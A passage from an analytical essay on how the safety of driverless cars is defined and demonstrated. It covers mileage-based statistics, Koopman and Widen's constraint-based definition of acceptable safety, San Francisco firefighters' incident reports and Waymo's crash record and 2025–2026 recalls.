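The human rate is also hard to define because it varies so much between places. A fleet would need 587 million death-free miles to show that it matches the 2019 rate in Massachusetts, but only 173 million for the rate in South Carolina. Koopman adds that companies have an incentive to choose a favourable baseline. They might count only crashes in which their car was mostly at fault, or compare driving in easy conditions with an average that includes dangerous ones.

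Finally, Koopman argues that some problems matter even if the overall rate is good, such as negligent driving or a shift of risk from one group of people to another. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports his related complaint that companies' safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents.

Ladkin (2025), also in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objected to the word "dated". RAND's calculations addressed a simple question and showed correctly that nobody could settle the matter by counting miles. Engineers had reached the same conclusion about aircraft almost a quarter of a century earlier. RAND's researchers had themselves pointed out that such calculations reveal little about how safe the vehicles are.

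The mathematics has not changed, but Ladkin's claim that no fleet could drive far enough in the near future looks weaker now that Waymo has driven more than 300 million miles. Koopman's objections apply however far a fleet drives.

### A million rare hazards

Test driving also has to uncover hazards that nobody thought of. It works better when there are a few fairly common hazards than when there are a huge number of very rare ones, the "heavy tail" that worries Koopman and Widen.

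If there were a million kinds of unexpected hazard and a car met each kind once in a billion miles on average, it would meet one of them every thousand miles, because 1,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1/1,000. The rate would be the same with a thousand kinds that each turned up once in a million miles. The table compares what happens in the two cases if the developer drives 300 million miles and perfectly fixes every hazard it meets.

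| | A thousand kinds | A million kinds |
|---|---|---|
| A car meets each kind | once in a million miles | once in a billion miles |
| Surprises at first | one every 1,000 miles | one every 1,000 miles |
| Kinds still unseen after 300 million miles | none | about 741,000 |
| Surprises after all the fixes | none | one every 1,350 miles |

In the second case, the developer has fixed about 259,000 kinds of hazard, but the cars are almost as likely as before to encounter an unexpected one.

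A developer can find out early which case it is closer to by counting repeats. Among the first 100 surprises, about five pairs would match if there were a thousand kinds, and almost certainly none would if there were a million. If test drivers keep reporting things that nobody has seen before, more driving of the same sort will not be enough.

The real incidents that Koopman and Widen list look like the second case. Robotaxis have dragged downed power lines and emergency tape along a street, and one drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete.

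However, a surprise need not hurt anyone, because the car can often slow down and leave plenty of room. A fleet that meets one surprise every thousand miles would match the human death rate if about one surprise in 100,000 were fatal. One fix can also remove many kinds of hazard. If engineers teach the car to stay off any surface that it cannot identify, it will avoid wet concrete, fresh tar and deep mud. The calculation with a million kinds of hazard is too pessimistic because it assumes that every fix helps with only one of them, but nobody knows by how much, since nobody can count the hazards that no car has met.

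### Scenarios, simulation and less serious crashes

Developers can get more evidence from fewer miles mainly by testing selected scenarios, driving in simulation or counting less serious crashes.

#### Scenario-based testing

Most miles are uneventful, so developers can save time by testing difficult situations separately. The UN working group on automated driving bases its assessment method on this idea. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes the method's five parts: simulation, tests on a proving ground, tests on public roads, an audit of the manufacturer's procedures, and monitoring of vehicles in service. The scenarios come from databases that organizations fill with accident records and ordinary traffic data. European projects are connecting these databases so that a developer can search them all at once for scenarios that fit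 its ODD.

How a manufacturer shows that it meets a requirement depends on how specific the requirement is. For a specific one, such as a minimum following distance, it can submit a table of test cases with a pass or fail for each. For a general one, such as avoiding all reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, it also needs to argue which collisions those are. For a vague one, such as keeping steady in the lane to avoid confusing other drivers, it describes how the car behaves, and the authority can make spot checks.

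A developer can also use scenario tests to estimate total risk. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked bus once every 1,000 miles, and the car hits the pedestrian in 2 of 100,000 simulated variations. That makes two collisions per 100 million miles. If one in ten is fatal, this scenario contributes 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, about a fifth of the human rate. The developer repeats this for every scenario in the ODD and adds up the results.

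An error in any of these numbers causes an error in the total. If pedestrians step out twice as often as estimated from the database, the scenario contributes 0.4 deaths. The total also leaves out any scenario missing from the databases. Linking databases makes such gaps less likely but cannot rule them out.

Another difficulty is deciding what counts as good driving in each scenario. The paper reports one attempt, in which professional driving assessors rate human drivers and researchers turn the ratings into formulas for acceptable behaviour. So far this has worked as a proof of concept for following other cars on motorways. Extending it to every scenario and to driving habits across Europe would be a much larger job.

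#### Simulation

Developers can simulate millions of miles of driving overnight without endangering anyone. They can also repeat the junction with the police officer using different lighting, uniforms and gestures, provided someone has thought to include an officer. But they have to show that the simulation is realistic. If the simulated tyres grip a wet road too well, a car that stops in time in the simulation may hit a pedestrian on a real road.

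Betschinske and colleagues rated ten ways of reducing real test driving, and stress that the ratings are their own judgement. The amount of real driving saved by virtual test drives is easy to calculate, but developers cannot yet rely on them because important steps are still missing, and testers need to know how the system works internally. Scenario-based testing received middling ratings on most criteria. The researchers conclude that none of the ten can fully replace driving on real roads.

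#### Less serious crashes

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a fleet can show much sooner that it causes fewer of them.

| Event | Human rate | Event-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.02 per 100 million miles (first half of 2026) | 294 million |
| Reported injury | 77 per 100 million miles (2013, from RAND) | 3.9 million |
| Injury crash where Waymo operates | 3.77 per million miles (from El Español) | 0.8 million |

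Even a fleet that has some crashes can be shown to be safer than human drivers. Over ten million miles at the last rate in the table, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes. A fleet that was equally dangerous would have 19 or fewer less than once in 500 tries, so 19 crashes would be strong evidence that a fleet was safer. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), who work at Waymo, compared their cars' injury crashes with human benchmarks after only 7.14 million miles.

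The weakness of this method is that injuries do not reliably predict deaths. If human drivers cause one death for every 300 injury crashes, a fleet with 80% fewer injury crashes would have 60 over the same distance. If one in 50 of these were fatal, the fleet would cause 1.2 deaths, 20% more than human drivers. This could happen if the vehicles avoided nearly all minor collisions but occasionally failed to see a pedestrian while driving at full speed.

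The human benchmark is also less certain for minor crashes, because drivers don't report all of them. Clubic reports that Waymo applies a 32% correction to human injury crashes for this reason. A larger correction makes the fleet look safer by comparison. Deaths seldom go unreported, so the fatality benchmark is the most reliable, though it would also take the longest to beat.

### Validation after release

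Koopman and Widen observe that the car industry normally presumes a vehicle is safe once series production begins, and treats any later defect as a failure of development or manufacturing. This approach suits automated vehicles less well because their software keeps changing and their developers cannot have seen every hazard.

ISO 21448 requires the developer to keep monitoring vehicles in service and to check whether it estimated the remaining risk accurately at release. The UN method includes similar monitoring over the vehicle's whole life, including after software updates. The European research project CERTAIN, which runs until 2028, is supposed to work out how to do this in practice.

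UL 4600 ties this monitoring to the safety case through *safety performance indicators*. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and the maker has to correct the car or the argument. A company might track average braking force for passenger comfort, but that figure becomes a safety performance indicator only when a safety claim depends on it.

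The following example, with invented numbers, uses the robotaxi that blocked a fire engine.

- **Claim:** the fleet delays an emergency vehicle by more than 30 seconds at most once in a million miles.
- **Measurement:** the number of such delays each week.
- **Threshold:** ten delays in a week in which the fleet drives four million miles.

A fleet that exactly met the claim would average four delays a week. The threshold is higher, at ten, because the weekly number varies by chance. A fleet averaging four would reach ten in only about one week in 123, so the company would have a false alarm about every two years. If a software update doubled the true rate to eight delays a week, the fleet would reach ten in about 28% of weeks, and the company would typically notice within a month.

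Deaths would be too rare to provide such a warning. At the fatality rate of human drivers, a fleet of this size would be involved in about one death every 25 weeks. If an update doubled that rate, the company might need years to distinguish the change from bad luck.

An indicator can also measure how often cars encounter unfamiliar situations. If the safety case assumes one every 10,000 miles and the cars report one every 1,000, the developer has underestimated how common such situations are, even if no car has hit anything.

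All of this depends on the company noticing the events. A car that failed to recognize a siren will not record that it held up a fire engine, so the company also needs reports from the fire department. The company chooses its own indicators and thresholds, and could set a threshold so high, say 40 delays a week, that it never triggers an alarm.

Regulators would need comparable data from every company to check such choices. According to Infobae, David Harkey, who heads the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body of American car insurers, thinks current crash data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University add that it is difficult to compare companies' figures without uniform standards.

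## Koopman's definition: acceptable safety as meeting every constraint

Koopman and Widen propose that a vehicle has acceptable safety only if it meets every limit its stakeholders impose. A limit on the crash rate is just one of these, and the fire department's requirements also count. A company that sets its alarm threshold at 40 delayed fire engines a week might never reach it, but the fire department would hardly call its cars safe.

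### The argument in five steps

1. The older standards mostly treat safety as reducing the risk from identified hazards to an acceptable level, in conditions the designers understand.
2. In an ordinary car, the driver deals with everything else. A driverless car has to cope with an unpredictable world, enforce its own operating limits, fit in with other people's activities, and respect legal and ethical limits.
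3. A car that does any of these badly can be unacceptable even if it rarely crashes.
4. Designers cannot turn all such failures into hazards, each with a probability and a severity, before release.
5. Safety should therefore mean satisfying a set of constraints, and sufficient reduction of risk should be one of them.

The second step is hard to dispute. A taxi driver hears sirens, understands tape across a street and knows not to park in front of a fire station, although no carmaker wrote requirements for these things.

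The main evidence for the third step comes from San Francisco's firefighters. Mission Local (2023), a local news site, published the 55 reports they had written about driverless cars by 8 August 2023, most of them since May. The department first filed these as "Unusual Occurrence" reports, then renamed the form "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" in June.

Unpredictable conditions caused trouble on 21 March, when two Cruise cars drove through caution tape during a violent windstorm and caught fallen trolley wires on their roofs. They continued uphill until the tension in the wire stopped them. According to the report, this would have been much more dangerous if the wire had been live. Koopman and Widen suggest that software may classify the tape as a bit of plastic that cannot damage the car, whereas a person understands that it means "keep out".

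Firefighters wrote four reports that day, more than on any other, and a record number of trees fell in the city. Many human drivers would have stayed at home. A driverless car needs either software that recognizes when conditions have become too bad or an operator who keeps it off the road. The reports illustrate this need, although they do not establish that the storm was outside the cars' ODD.

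Koopman and Widen call the third problem an "ad hoc" system of systems. Robotaxis, fire stations, phone networks and other drivers all affect one another, but nobody designed them to work together. On 7 June a Waymo blocked a fire engine in its station for more than eight minutes, until someone could switch the car to manual mode. On 14 July a Cruise car was stopped where a ladder truck needed to set up outside a burning apartment building full of people. The crew waited 30 seconds, but the car did not move. A stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone, so software designed only to avoid collisions need not move it.

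*Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp et al., 2023), the city's presentation to the state regulator, lists the rules that apply. California drivers must yield to emergency vehicles, must not stop within 15 feet of a fire station's driveway, and must not drive over a fire hose. A human driver who fails to yield pays $490 and gets a point on their licence. On 9 May a Cruise car ran over several lengths of hose and caused several thousand dollars of damage. Nobody was hurt, so there was no harm under ISO 26262, but the car had still broken the law.

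#### How far the evidence goes

The reports are firefighters' accounts, and the companies did not publish their own counts of unexpected stops. The city had received almost 600 reports of driverless car incidents of all kinds by August 2023, which it thought was probably a fraction of the true number. It gave no comparable count for human drivers, who also block fire engines, so the reports cannot show that robotaxis were worse. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that people make all these mistakes. They claim that the mistakes are safety problems whoever makes them, and the reports support that claim without a comparison with human drivers.

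The fourth step is weaker, because a regulator has now used the older vocabulary for the problem that Koopman and Widen thought it handled badly. In a letter to developers of driverless vehicles on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. It denied that emergency scenes were rare edge cases, and called the inability to detect and respond properly to them a "functional insufficiency", which is a term from ISO 21448. Koopman and Widen could reply that the regulator had to point this out three years after the San Francisco reports, which suggests that developers had not been reading the standard that way.

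Koopman and Widen also argue that a design team cannot analyze every way a car might disrupt a city, as the older method requires. They prefer simple rules. One rule might require a robotaxi to leave the travel lanes whenever a fire truck with its lights and siren on is nearby, regardless of the collision risk its software estimates. The robotaxi might also have to avoid a street where another robotaxi is already stuck.

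But somebody still has to think of each rule, and people thought of these two after robotaxis had caused the problems. So a list of constraints can be as incomplete as a list of hazards. Koopman and Widen partly accept this, since they expect some requirements to emerge only after release, for example from future court decisions.

### The proposed definitions

Besides the wider definitions of risk and loss, Koopman and Widen propose these four:

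- **Safety constraint:** a limit that stakeholders' requirements place on "risk or other aspects of the system".
- **Acceptable:** "meets all safety constraints as shown by a safety case".
- **Safety case:** a structured argument, backed by evidence, that "safety engineering efforts have ensured a system meets a comprehensive set of safety constraints".
- **Safety engineering:** the methodical work of making sure that a system satisfies every safety constraint "throughout its lifecycle". It includes at least hazard analysis, risk assessment, risk mitigation, validation, and learning from vehicles in service.

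They advise against using "safe" on its own and prefer "acceptable safety", because the constraints specify who must find the safety acceptable.

A constraint need not mention risk. For example, CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week* reports that the city's transport agency kept robotaxis out of the northern waterfront between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m. for three days in October 2026, to avoid congestion and protect pedestrians. Ordinary taxis could still enter. A robotaxi in the zone during those hours would have broken the rule even if it had driven perfectly.

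#### What stays from ISO 26262

Koopman's definition treats absence of unreasonable risk, which is ISO 26262's whole definition of safety, as one possible constraint among several. Other constraints include positive risk balance, limits on each individual risk and limits on total risk. Engineers still perform hazard analysis and risk assessment, but for every constraint and not only for malfunctions. A team could therefore keep its safety goals and ASILs and add to them.

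Koopman and Widen tried to stay close to the existing wording. They accept that ISO 26262 might keep narrower terms, as long as a company that uses their broader ones can still conform to the standard.

#### How UL 4600 differs

Under UL 4600, a vehicle is "safe" if the remaining risk of the whole item is acceptable "as defined by the safety case". "Acceptable" means sufficient to achieve the overall risk that the safety case determines. The maker therefore chooses the level of risk and argues that the vehicle achieves it.

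This freedom is partly deliberate. In Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Koopman explained that companies may build their vehicles however they like but have no such flexibility in how they describe their safety. Under the newer definitions, the maker still writes the safety case, but the requirements it must meet come from stakeholders.

UL 4600 also limits the safety case to showing that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Koopman and Widen drop the phrase "in a given environment" because it assumes that something keeps the system in that environment. Invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a fleet causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles inside its ODD, about half the human rate, but 100 deaths per 100 million miles outside it. If 1% of its miles are outside, its overall rate is

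0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles,

which is about 50% worse than human drivers. A safety case restricted to the ODD could correctly describe the fleet as twice as safe as human drivers.

A careful maker using UL 4600 would probably notice this, because the standard lists many unusual conditions to consider. The change mainly affects a careless maker, who could otherwise use the phrase to leave those miles out. It doesn't require a robotaxi to be able to drive anywhere, since the car may still refuse a trip or stop. For a system with a human operator, the safety case can make that person responsible for staying within the limits.

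### Eight constraints

Koopman's 2026 essay on what is "safe enough" gives eight example constraints, mostly as comparisons with human drivers.

| Constraint | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | No worse overall than comparable human-driven vehicles on various measures of harm |
| Defensive driving | As good at avoiding crashes as a competent commercial driver |
| No risk transfer | No substantive increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users |
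| Absence of unreasonable risk | No unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall |
| Road rules | Obeys them except where a reasonable human driver would have good reason not to |
| Non-negligence | No behaviour that could cost a human driver their licence |
| Standards | Conforms to the industry's safety and security standards |
| Transport system risk | Does not make transport as a whole more dangerous |

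The list has changed over time. Koopman and Widen's *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* has six criteria, and Koopman (2024), in *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles*, has seven, including "sustainable trust". The newest version has eight. It puts more weight on driving behaviour and adds the risk of the whole transport system. Ethical and equity concerns, which used to have their own entry, now appear only among further considerations. Koopman offers the eight criteria as examples, but if a vehicle must meet *every* constraint to be acceptably safe, the result depends on which list one uses.

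Some thresholds also need more work before anyone can apply them. A fleet's cars all have the same driver, in effect, so it is unclear how to count licence points. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week and earns one point per million miles. It would collect four points a week, while a person who drove equally well for 10,000 miles a year would get one point in a century. Koopman calls this a complex topic but thinks ignoring reckless driving until someone dies cannot be right.

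#### Satisficing

Koopman bases this approach on "satisficing", an idea from the American social scientist Herbert Simon. Someone who satisfices sets a threshold for each thing that matters and accepts an option that meets them all, instead of looking for the best possible one. Koopman's analogy is a person shut in a room for several days, who needs both air and water. Beyond a certain point, extra air cannot make up for a lack of water.

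Here are three invented car designs, with death rates per 100 million miles.

| | All deaths | Pedestrian deaths | Meets both thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1.0 | 0.20 | – |
| Design A | 0.4 | 0.30 | No, because pedestrians are worse off |
| Design B | 0.6 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Design C | 0.9 | 0.20 | Yes |

An engineer who minimizes total deaths picks design A, while one who satisfices rejects A and can accept either B or C. Over the 3.3 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year, C would kill 9,900 more people than B, but both have acceptable safety. Koopman allows companies to improve beyond the thresholds but does not require it.

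Koopman criticizes "absence of unreasonable risk" for putting little pressure on companies to keep improving, but his thresholds have the same weakness unless one of them requires improvement. The journal paper with Widen avoided this weakness by accepting ALARP, which would require the maker of design C to move to B if the change were cheap. The eight constraints in the 2026 essay do not include ALARP.

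### Ten thousand children

In Koopman's main thought experiment, every car in the United States becomes driverless overnight, and annual road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000. But everyone who dies is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a car that was speeding and had just run a red light. Koopman stresses that he does not expect this to happen.

| Constraint | Verdict |
|---|---|
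| Positive risk balance | Met, if one counts total deaths |
| Defensive driving | Violated, because a competent driver slows down near a school |
| No risk transfer | Violated, because far more children die on crossings than before |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Violated, because 10,000 identical crashes point to a defect |
| Road rules | Violated |
| Non-negligence | Violated |
| Standards | Cannot be judged from the number of deaths |
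| Transport system risk | Met, because total road deaths fall by three quarters |

The cars are acceptable under positive risk balance but not under the constraints. The case shows, as Koopman argues, that safety involves more than positive risk balance.

However, these cars would also pose an unreasonable risk under ISO 26262, so the example is not an argument against the standard's definition. The cars presumably were not designed to run red lights, so they are malfunctioning in the standard's sense, and hardly any society would accept the result.

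In a harder example from Koopman, robotaxis eliminate the risk of death for their passengers, who are mostly well off, but triple the risk to pedestrians. Cars killed 7,522 pedestrians in the United States in 2022, so about 22,600 would die each year, though total deaths would still fall by more than 17,000. If the crashes had no common cause and the cars broke no laws, the ban on risk transfer might be the only constraint they violated.

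One could try to include the pedestrians' interests in a single score by giving their deaths more weight. Koopman asks whether a pedestrian's death should then count as twice as bad as a passenger's, or three times. In this example the answer decides the outcome:

| Weight of a pedestrian's death | Score with human drivers | Score with robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 22,566 |
| 2 | 47,522 | 45,132 |
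| 3 | 55,044 | 67,698 |

The robotaxis are an improvement with a weight of two but make things worse with a weight of three. Koopman concludes that the whole method is wrong, because the people who choose the weights can let one group's safety outweigh another's.

A constraint makes it simpler to decide whether a fleet is acceptable, but it also involves a judgement about how much each group's deaths matter, and somebody has to defend that judgement. Anyone who rejects this fleet is willing to give up a net saving of 17,000 lives a year to prevent 15,000 additional pedestrian deaths. That may be the right choice, since the pedestrians never agreed to the risk and gain nothing from it.

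### Who sets the thresholds?

Koopman wants stakeholders to "get a say" in the thresholds and in how to measure them. He does not specify how they should decide or what happens when they disagree.

In June 2023 San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, warned that someone could be killed because a robotaxi was in the way, and told ABC7 San Francisco that the city had "gotten lucky so far". On 7 August she and her colleagues asked the California Public Utilities Commission to let Cruise and Waymo expand only in steps, depending on their performance. The fire department was a stakeholder, but the commission made the decision, and three days later it approved the expansion. On 16 August San Francisco (2023) filed a motion to suspend the approval for Cruise. Less than two months after the vote, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along the street, and the company stopped operating.

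Thresholds for the same behaviour can also differ so much that a fleet could meet one every day and fail another. In 2023 the fire department wanted cars to respond to its directions immediately, because a fire can double in size in a minute. *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a city supervisor proposed charging companies whenever a vehicle impedes an emergency response. California has since passed a law with a much looser limit. According to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, penalties will apply from July 2028 when a vehicle blocks emergency workers for more than 30 minutes. None of the incidents that Mission Local highlighted in 2023 clearly lasted longer than that.

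Federal rules may eventually settle some of this. Pho (2026) reports in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* that Congressman Kevin Mullin has proposed national standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency workers. NHTSA announces in *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it has begun to develop performance standards for automated vehicles.

Public opinion alone could set an impossible threshold. Koopman and Widen cite a survey in which people would tolerate cars four to five times safer than human drivers but would broadly accept only cars a hundred times safer. By the formula in the previous section, a fleet would need to drive about 29 billion miles without a death to demonstrate that it was a hundred times safer, which would take almost 150 years at 200 million miles a year.

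### What if no design meets them all?

By Koopman's definition, a design that violates even one constraint is unacceptable, however good it is otherwise. If no design passes, a company can improve the car, restrict where it drives, or ask the stakeholders to relax a threshold. Restricting where the car drives is often easiest. The cars in the school-zone example could stay away from schools until engineers had fixed the problem.

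Sometimes two constraints conflict. Following Koopman and Widen's rule about leaving the travel lanes for a fire truck would be dangerous if a cyclist were riding beside the robotaxi. The Cruise crash involved such a conflict, because the car dragged the pedestrian while trying to clear the lane. The rules therefore need exceptions or an order of priority. Koopman allows justified departures from traffic law, such as crossing a solid line to let an ambulance through, but does not rank the eight constraints.

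Chance can also make a good design appear to fail. Koopman and Widen name ten examples of groups who should not bear more risk, including children, cyclists, road workers and people with darker skin. Suppose a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers for all ten, and each group's statistical test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding an increase in risk. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To limit false alarms, regulators would need stricter tests, which take longer. Koopman's word "substantive" gives them some room to ignore small differences.

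### Does waiting cost lives?

The most serious objection is that people die while a company works on its remaining constraints. RAND's 2017 study argued for releasing automated cars once they are somewhat better than human drivers. Koopman and Widen say it popularized the idea that a 10% improvement is enough. If all American cars became 10% safer tomorrow, about 4,000 fewer people would die each year, so a three-year delay would mean about 12,000 more deaths.

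No company can replace all American cars at once. A fleet the size of Waymo's drives about 200 million miles a year, and human drivers would be involved in about two deaths over that distance. If the fleet's death rate were 10% lower than human drivers', it would prevent about one death every five years. Keeping a fleet of this size off the road for a year would therefore directly lead to very few additional deaths.

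The argument for early release depends more on its later effects. If early driving helps engineers improve the cars, a year's delay now could postpone the transition by a year. If the mature technology saved 30,000 lives a year, that postponement would eventually lead to about 30,000 more deaths. But a constraint delays learning only if the cars have to stop driving. If a fleet avoids school zones, engineers can still learn from its driving everywhere else.

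Koopman and Widen also discuss a bolder version of the argument, in which society accepts cars that are worse than human drivers for a while to develop better ones sooner. They object that this puts people on the road today at risk for the benefit of future road users. It is also uncertain when, or whether, the benefit will arrive. They give the example of a pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in 2018, long before one would expect a death at the rate of human drivers.

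One of their replies to the more moderate version is that a company cannot know at release that its cars save lives. When they wrote, robotaxi companies each claimed one to three million miles, while the United States had about one road death per 74 million miles driven. This argument is weaker for Waymo now, although Koopman maintained in 2026 that no company had enough data for a credible conclusion about deaths. The argument still applies to any new company.

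Another reply is that a good average safety record does not excuse negligence. As they put it, someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". This is true of criminal guilt, but it does not settle whether to release a technology. A court could punish a company for a negligent crash and let the rest of its fleet keep driving.

Their third reply is that people may reject the technology after a few shocking incidents, which could delay it more than the constraints would. Cruise is some evidence for this, because one crash stopped the company when it was planning to put several thousand cars in San Francisco.

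Koopman says he is not asking for perfection, and he sees no reason to hold a car back for further improvements once it meets every threshold. But he accepts that the constraints may reduce the number of lives saved. He expects public acceptance to begin with cars that save "potentially not-quite-as-many lives" while meeting the other constraints, and the number of lives saved to increase later. In the invented example, choosing design B over design A would mean 6,600 more deaths a year nationwide in total, though 4,950 fewer pedestrians would die. Someone who thinks that only total deaths matter would still choose design A.

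### Is more travel a harm?

The last of the eight constraints concerns the whole transport system. Koopman prefers to count deaths per head of population, because a cheap robotaxi service might attract people from buses and trains, which are much safer, or lead them to travel more. Suppose human drivers in a city cover a billion miles a year at one death per 100 million miles, so ten people die. Robotaxis then replace them and halve the death rate per mile, but people travel 2.5 billion miles a year, so annual deaths rise to 12.5.

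A reader who commented on Koopman's essay agreed that drawing passengers away from safer transport should count against robotaxis, but objected to counting new trips against them too. Those trips might include a blind person visiting friends. Society could also prevent deaths by strictly enforcing a 40 mph limit on motorways, but most people would presumably refuse, because they value the travel more than the reduction in risk.

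Koopman mentions service for people with limited mobility as a further consideration but does not explain how to weigh it against additional deaths. His method makes this difficult, because a benefit cannot compensate for violating a constraint. One could instead set the threshold to count only trips that replace safer transport, but it would be hard to find out how each passenger would otherwise have travelled.

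It is also unclear who would have to meet this constraint. A company can make its cars drive more carefully, but it does not control how many people stop taking the bus, whereas a city can change that number with fares, road charges or better buses. If the limit applied to each company, a newcomer with excellent cars might fail to meet it because its competitors had already drawn passengers away from trains.

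## Waymo's fleet judged by each definition

As of early December 2026, whether Waymo's robotaxis count as safe depends on which definition one applies. Human drivers in the same cities have more than five times as many injury crashes per mile. Yet Waymo filed at least five safety recalls between December 2025 and November 2026, and California barred its driverless cars from freeways.

| Definition | Verdict | Main reason |
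|---|---|---|
| Functional safety (ISO 26262) | No clear violation, but arguable | The recalls concern software that misjudged traffic, not broken parts |
| SOTIF (ISO 21448) | Violated on freeways until Waymo stopped driving there; arguable in cities | Cars kept entering work zones after Waymo had tried to fix the problem |
| Positive risk balance | Met for injuries on city streets; unproven for deaths and on freeways | 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers |
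| US safety-defect test | Failed | Waymo itself decided that its cars had safety defects |
| Koopman's constraints | Not met | The cars broke traffic laws and had defects that led to recalls |

### The crash record

Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares Waymo's crashes, regardless of who caused them, with police-reported crashes of human drivers. Waymo adjusts the human rates to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The approximate counts below follow from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

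| Crashes involving | Human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Chance affects the first row more than the second. If one treats the human figures as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99% for serious crashes and about 79% to 85% for all injury crashes. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious, and marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get one in time. Even with two more serious crashes, the reduction would be about 91% instead of 95%.

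The figures provide little evidence about deaths because Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. The 271.3 million miles are also still short of the 294 million that a fleet would need to drive without a death to show that it matches human drivers.

The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, where most of the events behind the recent recalls took place.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently reached a similar result using data from about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It judged that 22% of 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. On that basis, TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million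 miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower.

In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study period ended before Waymo opened its freeway service in 2025.

Infobae reports that some critics argue Waymo's cars have a better safety record than the average car mainly because they brake automatically in emergencies. Their argument is a good reason not to credit the whole difference to Waymo's driving software, but a pedestrian benefits equally whichever part of the car prevents the collision.

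### Five recalls and a ban

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Known events | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses | 12 citations, no collisions | Software update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for a flooded lane | One, with an empty car | Tighter limits on where and when the cars drive, until a final remedy |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway work zones at speed | 13 | Software update and operational changes |
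| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and drove on | 11, no collisions | None yet; Waymo has stopped freeway rides |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove on after losing sight of an officer who had stopped them | One collision | Software update |

**School buses.** American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In August 2025 Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on. Waymo's account, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), attributes this to a feature meant to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The software had classified the stopped car as blocking the bus.

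In one case in Austin, a Waymo passed a school bus while a student was still in the road, according to a school district letter quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo had updated every car by 17 November 2025, before it filed the recall. The district kept recording violations, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo answered that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

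**Flooded roads.** On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross and carried on at a lower speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The same day, Waymo began excluding times and places with a high flood risk from its ODD.

**Work zones.** NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six Waymos that drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April, and seven that drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo says its software failed to recognize the work zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

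The problem came back, and Waymo recorded eight more entries into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the company tightened its limits on freeway driving on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November, and it added further restrictions over the next two days.

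On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) describes the two incidents that prompted the decision. On 5 November three cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. After the ban, Waymo suspended freeway rides in every city, although the order applied only in California.

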